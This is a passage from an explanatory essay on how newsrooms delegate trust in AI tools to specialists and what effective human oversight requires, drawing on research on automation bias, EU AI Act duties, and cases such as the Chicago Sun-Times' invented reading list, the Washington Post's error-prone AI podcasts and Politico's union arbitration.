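Journalists seem to have accepted the security measures mainly because the system was useful to them. They couldn't do the work without the documents, and 83% called the team's tools essential, so they had less reason to look for a way around the security that came with them. The team also took away most of the small decisions. In one group, people encrypted every message about the project, even one about what time to meet, so nobody had to judge which messages were sensitive. Staff helped people who changed phones and lost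 access, and ICIJ bought phones for some who had none.

Personal ties also helped make this trust reasonable. The first hundred or so participants were all ICIJ members, and a member who brought in a colleague had to make sure that the colleague followed the rules. Anyone who broke them could be excluded from future projects. Journalists could also influence the systems. When they asked for a way to search for many names at once, the team built it.

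McGregor and colleagues don't claim to know which of these factors mattered, and there are reasons for caution. ICIJ designed and ran the survey, and only a third of the outside journalists answered it. Those who hated the security rules may have been less likely to reply. The PGP rule, the strictest, also seems to have come late. Contributors could at first reset their passwords through Hushmail, an easier encrypted email service, and McGregor and colleagues say only that PGP keys were compulsory "by summer 2016", after publication. The PGP rule therefore probably doesn't explain the whole year of secrecy.

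### Why this trust was better founded

By Goldman's tests, the journalists had unusually good grounds for trusting ICIJ's team. Many had been ICIJ members during its earlier leak investigations, so they knew something of the team's track record. The team's interests matched theirs, since a leak would have ruined ICIJ as well. "Nobody would ever come to us again," one editorial leader warned them. The team had also consulted outside security experts, without revealing what documents it had, and regularly explained the stakes to the journalists. The journalists had good reason to think that somebody had assessed the encryption, though most of them couldn't have done so themselves.

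Editorial leaders had also decided that protecting the source and keeping the project secret justified some inconvenience, and the technologists then worked out how to do both. The technologists sometimes disagreed about methods. The team dropped Hushmail partly because one technologist found its security impossible to assess, and two technologists rejected an encrypted database called CryptDB for different reasons. Journalists could reasonably leave these disagreements to the technologists because everyone agreed on what the tools had to protect.

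The reporter with the hospital recording has much less reason to trust her IT department. It may be just as skilled as ICIJ's team, but it bought a transcription service for general office use and may never have heard of her source. ICIJ's training material told journalists not to put the documents into outside services for translation or text recognition. A similar rule about confidential recordings would have protected the hospital employee, because the reporter would still have been deferring, but to people who had considered her source.

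ICIJ's journalists were not completely safe, however. One partner organisation accidentally showed the address of a project system on television, and the team had to disconnect everyone and move the system. Another time, a partner's computer sent strange requests to the systems, and ICIJ never learned why. McGregor and colleagues found no systematic way of detecting a break-in, and no checks on whether journalists followed the advice about their own computers. The absence of a known breach is therefore weaker evidence of security than it may seem.

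The team had also designed the systems to protect against criminals, companies and the politicians named in the documents, but it deliberately left governments out, reasoning that they could recover lost tax. That was probably a sensible decision for this leak, and it made storing the documents on Amazon's servers acceptable. A reporter who used the same systems for a leak from an intelligence agency would be trusting the team to handle a threat it had chosen not to plan for.

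## What human oversight requires and where delegated trust undermines it

ICIJ's journalists had good reason to leave encryption to the technologists, because people who understood the threat had examined the tools and could change them. A newsroom that promises human oversight of its AI is similarly claiming that a person is watching the system and can step in when it goes wrong. How well that oversight works depends on what the person knows and can do.

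### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to define when such supervision works. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power, and neither does a complaints procedure that everyone ignores.
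- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out, which takes attention. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may find the job so dull that their mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

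Sterz and colleagues don't list time as a separate requirement. They treat time pressure as weakening knowledge and power, since a person with a few seconds to react can't learn much and may miss the chance to intervene. For newsrooms, it seems simpler to ask about time directly, because an editor can have excellent self-control and still have forty items to approve before six o'clock.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context. But an overseer needs all of them, so strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editor has a 20% chance of knowing about a fault in a tool. If she knows, she has a 50% chance of being able to act on it, an 80% chance of finding the time and a 90% chance of wanting to. Her chance of stopping the fault is the product of these, about 7%. Reminding her of her duties until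 she is certain to want to act raises this only to 8%. If telling her what the specialists know raises her chance of knowing about the fault to 80%, her chance of stopping it rises to about 29%.

Sterz and colleagues also hold that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. A reporter who could not have known about a vendor's training setting is therefore not responsible for leaving it on, which seems right. Read literally, the definition also excuses a reporter who could have found out with one email but never sent it, because she lacked the knowledge when it mattered. That is less convincing, since most people would blame her for not asking, at least if she had some reason to think asking was her job. Delegated trust often produces this kind of ignorance, which is partly chosen, often for sensible reasons.

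### Which condition each cause of deference removes

The reasons that journalists leave tool decisions to others damage different conditions.

| Why the journalist defers | What it mainly removes | What may still be there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't know that the tool uses AI | Knowledge | Time, authority and concern for sources |
| Can't judge the tool, or the vendor keeps the details secret | Knowledge | Authority to refuse the tool |
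| Has no time to look into it | Time, and therefore knowledge | The skill to understand the answer |
| Believes a specialist has dealt with it | Knowledge, without the journalist noticing | Everything else |
| Has no say in the decision | Power, and eventually the wish to try | A good understanding of the problem |
| Thinks it has nothing to do with the job | A reason to act | Time and authority |

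Confidence in a specialist differs from the other causes of missing oversight because it keeps people from noticing that oversight is missing. A reporter who has no time to examine the transcription service knows that she hasn't examined it. If she believes that the IT department has examined it, she thinks the oversight exists and has no reason to ask for time, training or authority.

Trusting a specialist does no harm if the specialist has actually checked the system, because the specialist is then the overseer and the reporter doesn't need to be one. Delegated trust undermines oversight when nobody in the chain meets the conditions for it, or when the newspaper treats the reporter as a safeguard while she relies on the specialist. The Dutch interviewees who passed questions about ethics to technical or legal colleagues could have been in either position.

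People who have no say lose power first and then probably understanding, since few people keep studying a problem they aren't allowed to solve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on co-design workshops, relates Sterz and colleagues' conditions to job design. It recommends giving overseers autonomy, a stimulating task and a role they can identify with, partly because satisfying work may make people more likely to want to do it well. That is plausible, but overseers who enjoy their work still can't stop anything if they lack authority.

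Some overseers have a reason to intervene and a stronger reason not to. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite the best job candidates for interview and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper. A product manager who must launch a recommender by Friday and also certify that it is ready has a similar conflict.

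### A named reviewer who cannot find the fault

Suppose a newspaper uses a language model to summarise its articles and assigns an editor to review the summaries. She knows the subject, has an hour to do it and can reject any summary. She compares each one with the article and catches an invented figure, so the oversight appears to be good.

She can still miss faults in the system, just as a reporter who corrects every transcript can miss the vendor's training setting. If the model tends to cut the opposition's reply from council reports, each cut may look like a reasonable way to save forty words. The bias shows only when somebody counts across a few hundred summaries, and her job is to read them one at a time. If the team told the model to write for people who click on short items, she can improve the wording of every summary without learning that somebody made that choice.

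The newspaper may also decide which summaries she sees. Sterz and colleagues list preselection among the features that can help an overseer, because software that picks out the doubtful cases lets her concentrate on them. But it also makes her dependent on whoever designed the selection. Suppose the model writes 1,000 summaries a month, 20 of which contain a serious error. The software sends her 50 summaries, including 12 of the 20 bad ones, and she catches 90% of those, or about 11. The newspaper still publishes about nine serious errors. She never saw eight of them, but if one causes a scandal, the newspaper will have a named human reviewer on record.

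A reviewer's job also gets harder when the system works well. Automation bias is especially likely when a system is usually right, because it then makes sense for people to turn their attention elsewhere. After a long period without consequences, they may develop what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". A reviewer who reads 25 outputs a month from a tool with a 2% rate of serious errors will encounter one about every two months. As models improve, she will encounter fewer, and those that remain will probably be harder to spot.

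### Do reviewers catch errors?

One experiment suggests that even experts who can see the evidence often miss a system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard risk categories with help from what they believed was an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions were correct in ten practice cases, then wrong in 12 of the next 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists picked the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

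These radiologists had the image, the training and full authority to disagree. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the system's suggestion was wrong. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they would be with a good commercial tool, so the participants had more chances to become suspicious than most reviewers get. By contrast, the hospital radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues watched mostly dismissed the AI. Habitually deferring to the system and habitually dismissing it are both failures of oversight, and which one occurs seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

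Overseers sometimes do well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a US child-welfare agency. A technical fault had made some risk scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow those scores. They could draw on the call itself and other records, much as the Dutch intelligence officers could draw on police reports.

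The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. His two main objections are that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems, because an agency can point to the human supervisor instead of fixing the system or deciding not to use it. He proposes that institutions should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it before relying on them to do so.

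Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but think it would be a mistake to abandon human oversight before establishing what makes it effective. They also find it ironic that organisations often introduce AI because it is supposed to outperform human experts, then appoint the same experts to supervise it.

Green was writing about governments, whose decisions can take away people's benefits or liberty. Editors have long checked reporters' copy, so reviewing text comes more naturally to them than second-guessing a risk score does to an official. His argument seems too strong for summaries and transcripts, but it fits decisions about tools much better. A newspaper that answers every question about a recommender by mentioning its editors is offering them as a guarantee, often without checking whether they could detect a problem.

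An overseer's position also affects how responsible they feel. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which some participants had a meaningful choice and others didn't. Those without one felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and the crash. This doesn't show that giving people a choice makes them catch more errors, but it suggests that a newspaper can't make its reviewers feel responsible just by putting their names on a form.

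### When knowledge, decisions and responsibility come apart

The review *FAccT-Checked* separates decision rights, epistemic warrant (recognised knowledge) and responsibility, which helps show what has happened to such a reviewer. In a traditional newsroom, one editor might have had all three for the front page. With a recommender, the product team may choose the target, the data scientists may be the recognised experts on how it works, and the editor-in-chief is responsible for what readers see.

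Epistemic warrant differs from Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access. The support engineer who manages the transcription accounts has warrant because colleagues accept his word, but he may never have examined the terms. The Dutch intelligence officers found what looked like a real fault in the crime predictions, but the data scientists dismissed it. An organisation can therefore lack effective oversight even when somebody in it knows about a problem, because it listens to somebody else.

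The review argues that authority is also moving to language models, without any newsroom deciding that it should. One reason it gives is that journalists tend to assume polished copy meets the newsroom's standards, because text in the house style has usually been past an editor. A model can imitate that style without any of the checking. An explanation attached to the output, such as a claim that the chosen sources "ensure balance", can make this worse by giving the journalist a reason to feel that somebody has thought about the choice. The review calls the resulting sense of distance from the decision a "moral buffer".

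This is a good account of how delegated trust might spread from colleagues to software. It is still mostly a hypothesis about newsrooms, because much of the research behind it concerns how people in general respond to computers. The reviewers searched widely and ended up with 209 records, but acknowledge that another team might have organised the same material differently.

They also describe responsibility gaps, where so many people and systems contribute to a harm that nobody can fairly attribute it to any one of them. In practice, someone usually gets the blame anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the blame falls on the human operator closest to the accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects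 the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. When the aircraft's speed readings failed, the autopilot disconnected and left control to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. The pilots got much of the blame, although others had designed the system that left them in that position.

A newspaper that promises human review can put a journalist in the same position. An editor who approves forty summaries an hour has accepted responsibility for each one, even if no one could check them that fast.

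Elish's argument still allows that the person nearest to a mistake can be at fault. A reporter who pastes a chatbot's answer into an article without reading it has the knowledge, the power and probably the time to do better. To distinguish a careless journalist from one who serves as a crumple zone, an investigator would have to ask which of the four conditions the journalist met before the mistake, and who was responsible for any that were missing.

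### The EU's rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties, but the strictest duties don't apply to most newsroom tools. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The Act calls whoever develops a system or puts their name on it a provider, and whoever uses one professionally a deployer.

| Duty | When it applies | Does it reach ordinary newsroom tools? |
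| --- | --- | --- |
| Support the development of staff AI literacy (Article 4) | Now, in amended form | Yes, including transcription services and chatbots that use AI |
| Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III | Rarely |
| Assign competent, trained and authorised people to oversee high-risk systems (Article 26) | From 2 December 2027 for the same uses | Rarely |
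| Disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest (Article 50) | Since 2 August 2026 | Yes for published text, unless it falls under the editorial exception |

The original Article 4 required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The amended version requires them only to take measures that support its development, and specifies that they needn't guarantee any individual's level. According to the *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, organisations don't need outside certificates, standard courses or a dedicated AI officer. It does recommend keeping records of who took part in which measures, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it led to harm.

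A newspaper could probably comply by teaching reporters how its transcription service works and where it tends to fail. That would be useful, but staff might still not learn whether the vendor trains on their recordings. The duty supports knowledge but doesn't give reporters time to use it or authority to refuse the tool.

Articles 14 and 26 come much closer to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Article 14 covers overseers' ability to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, law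 enforcement and border control. Transcribing interviews, recommending news and drafting articles aren't on the list. A newspaper that used AI to screen job applicants would probably be covered, so from late 2027 the law may require better oversight of AI used to hire reporters than of AI used to rank their articles.

The disclosure rule matters more to daily journalism. A newspaper that publishes an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision has to label it, unless the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the rule, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

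The European Commission interprets human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which must at least include checking the facts. Spelling checks, quick approvals, automated reviews and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't qualify. If AI substantially changes the text after an editor has signed it off, the exception no longer applies. The outlet should also publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, whether a named person, a post or a company.

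This is a fairly demanding standard for checking output, and an editor who approves forty summaries an hour would not meet it. But it only requires knowledge of the subject. A court reporter can properly review a summary of a verdict without knowing which model wrote it or what instructions the model followed. That makes sense for a rule about labelling text, but it also means that a newspaper can fully satisfy the exception even if nobody in the newsroom has examined the tool.

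Newspapers have to keep little evidence of their reviews. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, and the law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged it adequate for showing compliance. Signatories without established editorial procedures commit to identifying who holds editorial responsibility and describing the staff and measures behind their reviews, but they don't have to document each review. This spares newsrooms a great deal of paperwork, but it could also make it hard to establish months later whether anyone had read a particular summary.

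The rules do something useful about blame. Where a journalist uses AI under an employer's instructions and control, the European Commission regards the employer as the deployer, and the journalist as no separate deployer at all. An organisation can be a deployer without technical control over the system, provided it decides what the system is for and how staff use it. So a newspaper can't escape the disclosure duty by saying that only the vendor understands the model. (This settles who owes the duty under the Act. It wouldn't stop the newspaper from dismissing the journalist.)

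The AI Act's disclosure rule for text doesn't cover recommenders, because they rank articles rather than write them. But EU media law defines editorial responsibility as effective control over both the selection of material and its organisation. If no editor can see or change the order in which readers get the news, it is unclear who has effective control over its organisation.

### The reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times

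On 18 May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Its reading list recommended books by well-known authors, but more than half of the books didn't exist. A freelance writer had used AI to produce the list. King Features, a syndication company owned by Hearst, had sold the guide to the Sun-Times and a handful of other publications, including The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which reported on its own part. An article about hammocks in the same guide cited journal references that also seemed invented or that nobody could verify.

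In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, Victor Lim, a vice president at the company that owns the Sun-Times, said nobody at the company had reviewed the section. Historically, nobody had reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features either. Because the material came from a newspaper publisher, Lim said, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this".

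This is an almost pure case of delegated trust. The newspaper relied on King Features to edit the guide. FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* reports that King Features said it had "a strict policy" against using AI to create content. King Features seems to have relied on its writers to follow that policy, and the writer relied on the AI. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the section.

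None of them needed specialist knowledge to find the fault. Anyone at the newspaper could have searched for the first title and learned within a minute that Isabel Allende never wrote it. The newspaper was also free to leave the guide out, but nobody there thought it was their job to check it.

Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) pointed out that the paper had recently cut its editorial staff by 20%. The cut may well have made a review less likely by leaving staff less time. But if the paper had never reviewed these inserts, even before the cut, a fully staffed newsroom would probably have printed the same list.

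The case fits Elish's argument only partly. King Features dismissed the writer, whom 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* quotes as saying there were "no excuses" for missing something so obvious. He was the nearest human, but he also had the best chance to prevent the mistake, so much of the blame was fair. The newspapers said truthfully that their newsrooms had played no part in making the section, but that lack of involvement was the problem. Saying so didn't protect them much either, because readers had trusted the name on the front page. In an apology that Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* quotes, the chief executive of the Sun-Times' owner wrote that the paper had become "the poster child" for what could go wrong with AI, although the section "wasn't our actual work".

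The EU's disclosure rule might not have applied to a newspaper in this position. The European Commission doesn't count an organisation as a deployer if it only distributes other people's AI-generated content and had no authority over the use of AI. It is also doubtful whether a summer reading list concerns a matter of public interest. Lim said the Sun-Times was changing its policy to require internal editorial oversight of such material, which is probably more than the EU rule would have required.

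### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post had much better information about its AI product than the Sun-Times had about its reading list. On 10 December 2025, the Post announced "Your Personal Podcast", which turns its articles into an audio briefing for each listener. Tani's *‘Iterate through’* (2025), published in Semafor, reported that the company had tested the scripts in three rounds, and that between 68% and 84% had failed to meet its standards. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much "without introducing more risk". The product review team still recommended releasing the product. It planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom and warn listeners that the tool could make mistakes.

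Within two days, Post staff had found misattributed and invented quotations, along with commentary that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own, according to Tani's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (2025). The head of standards, Karen Pensiero, called the errors "frustrating for all of us". An editor wrote that if the paper were serious, it would withdraw the tool immediately, but the Post did not do so.

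The failure rates probably overstate how bad the scripts were, because the company had told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. Even if half of the failures were precautionary, between 34% and 42% of the scripts would have been unfit to publish. Most of this account also rests on one outlet's reading of internal documents and on four anonymous staff members. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* repeats the test results Semafor reported, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The Post declined to discuss its internal deliberations, but in its public defence it didn't dispute that the tool made errors. A spokesperson said that digital products normally go through a public test phase and that this one was clearly labelled as a beta.

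The company had run the tests, and the newsroom's own standard for them was whether a script was publishable, so ignorance can't explain this launch. Once the journalists heard the results on air, they did not defer to the product team. They knew about the errors, had a reason to act and took the time to complain, but on the reported facts they lacked the power to stop the release. Better training in how language models work would have changed very little, because the people with that power had a different aim and regarded errors as a normal part of trying out a new feature.

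The dispute was more about editorial values than technical facts. Both sides could accept that a large share of scripts failed and still disagree about whether a newspaper may publish such material with a warning. The staff union asked why it should support technology "held to a different, lower standard" than its members' articles (Chappell, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, NPR, 2025).

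At the Post, one language model wrote each script and a second checked it for accuracy, according to the head of product, Bailey Kattleman. This may have caught some errors, but a second model can't be held accountable for the ones it misses. Human editors could hardly have reviewed every episode, because each listener gets a different one. The app told listeners to "verify information" against the original articles. Listeners had access to those articles, but they had presumably chosen a podcast to avoid reading them, and if they found an invented quotation, they could only stop believing it.

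Under the European Commission's guidelines, a check by a second model would not count as human review. But the disclosure rule for text might not apply to a personal podcast. The rule covers text that a fairly large number of unrelated people can read, and the guidelines exclude a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. A personal podcast is harder to classify because the publisher starts it and thousands of people may hear nearly the same script. If regulators treat each episode as private, publishers will have the weakest disclosure duty for the text their editors are least able to check.

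## How newsrooms can make trust in specialists checkable

As far as the reporting shows, nobody at The Washington Post had agreed before the podcast tests what failure rate would stop the launch, and the editors who objected could not withdraw the product afterwards.

A newsroom can avoid this without asking everyone to audit every system. The reporter with the hospital recording can keep trusting the IT department if she can look up who examined the transcription service and what they did and didn't check, and if somebody at the newspaper can switch the service off. A one-page record would meet the first condition. If it listed price and login security as examined and the vendor's use of recordings as not examined, she would learn within a minute that nobody had done the check she was relying on.

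### Tests that journalists design

Someone who can't judge how a model works can still judge whether its output is good enough to publish. It is difficult to turn that judgment into a test that a technical team can run. Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, tried to do this with 23 people at a day-long workshop in the US. AI companies advertise their models with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a scoring method, but these rarely resemble newsroom work.

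Small groups discussed six uses of AI, including summarising, fact-checking and extracting data from documents, and six values, including accuracy, accountability and objectivity. For each value, participants had to say how an AI system might violate it and how they would set up a test case. Answers to those two questions would have helped the technologist in the Chinese study who asked what "fairness" meant and was told to just make it fair.

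Li and colleagues turned the results into a prototype "cookbook" for one task, information extraction, that newsrooms can adapt. They also describe how hard it is to translate values into metrics, because a metric that is easy to compute may not capture the value, and different people in a newsroom want different things from the same test.

This approach addresses lack of knowledge and gives journalists a part in choosing tools. The evidence that it works is thin so far. The workshop produced a design, which can't show that newsrooms using it choose better tools. The researchers also picked participants with experience of generative AI. Of the 23, five worked in academia and only three had "reporter" in their job title.

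### Good citations and invented facts

What a test measures can matter more than whether a test exists. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) describes a system that searches large document collections for investigative reporters. It uses small language models that run on the newsroom's own computer, so no vendor sees the documents. On a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory, a search typically took two to three hours.

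The model first summarises the collection and plans five to seven lines of search. It then writes a separate report on each, with a citation for every claim. A further step grades these reports for relevance and coverage, and the model merges those that pass into a final briefing.

The researchers tried three models on 64 articles and papers about AI's environmental impact and 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeenshire. They went through the separate reports claim by claim. For the fabrication score, they gave each invented claim one point if it was minor, two if major and three if critical, and averaged the totals per report.

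| Model | Documents | Claims supported by a cited passage | Citations that led nowhere | Fabrication score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 14B | Environment | 95% | 0% | 1.83 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Golf course | 98% | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Environment | 92% | 0% | 22.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Golf course | 100% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Environment | 100% | 10% | 8.57 |

(Gemma ran out of memory on the golf course documents.)

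GPT-OSS's citations all led to real passages in both collections, so a newsroom that tested only for this would have found no problems. But on the environmental documents, its average report contained the equivalent of seven or eight critical fabrications. It often referred to documents and facts that it had not found in its search. Hagar and colleagues suspect that it drew on its training data, which probably covered AI's environmental impact thoroughly and a Scottish planning dispute hardly at all. A newsroom that tested it only on local planning files would therefore have had no warning that it fabricated so much on a well-known subject.

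Gemma's figures look odd, since a report in which a citation supports every claim shouldn't contain many inventions. The researchers may have counted some material for one measure but not the other. A newsroom that receives such a table from its data team would do well to ask the team to explain the discrepancy.

The grading step assessed only relevance and coverage, and no later step corrected mistakes, so false claims in the separate reports passed unchanged into the final briefing. Merging the reports also introduced new errors. Qwen, the most reliable model, added two severe fabrications and one invalid citation when it merged its golf course reports. Testing each part of a system therefore doesn't replace testing its final output.

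Each score is an average of only six or seven reports, and current small models are probably better than the ones tested. The lesson about choosing what to measure will stay useful longer than the scores.

### Labels and a panel at the Financial Times

The Financial Times uses labels and training to help its journalists notice AI in their tools. The newspaper also hopes that openness with staff will reveal errors early, according to *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025). The study draws on internal documents and interviews with 12 senior managers and specialists at the newspaper.

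Three of the four editorial managers in the sample sat on an Editorial AI Use Case Panel, which, judging by its name, considers proposed uses of AI. Through a panel like this, editors can object before a launch, as they can in a steering group, and reporters can send questions. The newspaper also has an internal transcription service, which the researchers used for their interviews, partly for data security. The reporter with the hospital source lacked roughly this option.

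The Financial Times holds individuals accountable for their use of AI, and it labels AI features more prominently for readers when no person reviews the output. This seems sensible, but a label only shows a reporter that a feature uses AI, not whether anyone has compared the tool's summaries with the articles. The managers said that departmental silos, fatigue with internal messages and over-reliance on AI remained problems despite the labels and training.

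The interviews averaged only half an hour, and none was with an ordinary reporter. Liz Lohn was the newspaper's product director for AI when she did the research. This gave her unusual access, but it also meant her colleagues were describing AI policy to the person responsible for AI products. Lohn and Simon disclose this. To find out whether the labels work, someone could ask thirty reporters which of their tools use AI and compare their answers with the list.

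### From guidelines to controls in the workflow

Many newsrooms have no written guidance on AI. CNTI cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey from late 2024 in which about 80% of 221 journalists in the Global South said their newsroom had no AI policy. That share has almost certainly fallen since, but a lack of technical expertise, one of the obstacles to adopting a policy, will have persisted in many places.

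Newsrooms that have guidelines tend to have similar ones. Tomás Dodds, who worked on both Dutch interview studies, told the Reuters Institute that he considers this bad news. One reason to agree with him is that a newsroom can copy respectable rules from its competitors without examining its own tools.

Guidelines such as a rule against uploading confidential interviews can still save a great deal of time. But a rule about human review depends on the reviewer's attention, and newsrooms are running short of it. Ramaa Sharma spoke to 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for an August 2026 Reuters Institute article on AI governance. Nearly all the newsrooms still treated human oversight as their main safeguard, but several people said it was under strain. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said that middle managers were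 already "super packed" when she had to ask them to take on oversight. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who does a similar job at Czech Television, said it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets".

Some organisations have responded by building controls into the work, so that less depends on each reviewer's diligence.

The Indian publisher Scroll limits how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review, after close reading of such material caused fatigue. The limit directly addresses lack of time, but it would have little effect if Scroll published more AI-assisted material than staff could review within it, so Scroll has to cap publication as well.

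When Factchequeado, which serves Spanish-speaking audiences in the US, commissioned a chatbot for migrants, it negotiated regular automated testing with the vendor that built it, and its own staff evaluate the chatbot every two weeks. The vendor is the technology arm of Maldita, the Spanish fact-checking organisation that co-founded Factchequeado, so the two had unusually similar interests. A local newspaper buying a subscription from a large technology company would probably find it much harder to get such terms.

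James Fletcher of the BBC argued that people can spot certain faults only at scale. Nobody can tell from one translation whether a system favours male pronouns, but a count over 10,000 texts will show it. Kasper Lindskow of JP/Politiken similarly wants people to examine patterns across the output as well as single cases. Somebody still has to decide what to count, and a data scientist may not think to count omitted replies in council reports.

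These controls look more promising than more written principles, but the evidence for them is mostly description by the people in charge, and Sharma gives no figures on how many errors any of them prevented. Most newsrooms are also far from adopting such controls. In the FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA survey of 448 newsrooms that she cites, 57% had no AI representation. The most common measure of AI's success was efficiency, and a newsroom that measures only the time saved will count a skipped review as an improvement.

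### The union contract at Politico

Tests and labels do little for journalists who understand a problem but can't act on it. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News gained some power to act through their union, the PEN Guild, which ratified its first contract in 2024. The company agreed to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also agreed that any AI used in newsgathering would meet Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

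In August 2024, Politico put AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention on its homepage. Staff had one hour's warning, according to Futurism. In March 2025, Politico launched Report Builder, a tool made with the company CapitolAI that writes policy reports for subscribers from Politico's journalism. When a staff member asked what the nonexistent Basket Weavers Guild was lobbying for, the tool produced a plausible paragraph about data privacy, according to *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025). Another report treated the overturning of Roe v. Wade as a future possibility, although Politico had broken that story.

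Politico's management argued that Report Builder was a beta product, more like a search engine than a journalist. At the arbitration hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz conceded that the output he was shown did not reflect reality, but said the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review what it produced (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, quoting Nieman Lab).

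Schatz's argument is an extreme form of delegated trust. Editors usually let engineers build a tool on the understanding that editorial standards still apply to the result. Schatz argued that the standards did not apply because engineers had built the tool and no editor was checking it. If this argument had succeeded, any publisher could have escaped a promise of human oversight by removing people from the process.

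The arbitrator rejected it on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had violated the contract with both products by failing to give notice, to bargain and to provide human oversight, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The NewsGuild is the PEN Guild's parent union, so this is one party's account, but Politico has not disputed it. Politico's chief executive and editor-in-chief told staff "we respect the decision" and promised to follow through, in a statement that Ponsford printed in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (2025).

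The arbitrator also wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work. Better models may make that remark outdated, but they won't affect the findings on notice and oversight, which would hold even if a tool made no mistakes.

After months of further talks, Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as the union announced in the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This is the clearest case of journalists withdrawing their trust in a tool and getting it removed. But it took fifteen months to get from the first grievance to the ruling, and Report Builder was apparently still available when the two sides agreed to close it.

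The contract also leaves gaps. Its notice requirement applies to new tools that materially affect jobs, so a changed setting in a transcription account or a new weight in a recommender would probably not trigger it. In November 2026, Politico began letting a small group of energy subscribers use its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot (Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*). Outside companies run these assistants, and it is unclear who, if anyone, would oversee the summaries they produce.

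### What other unions have asked for

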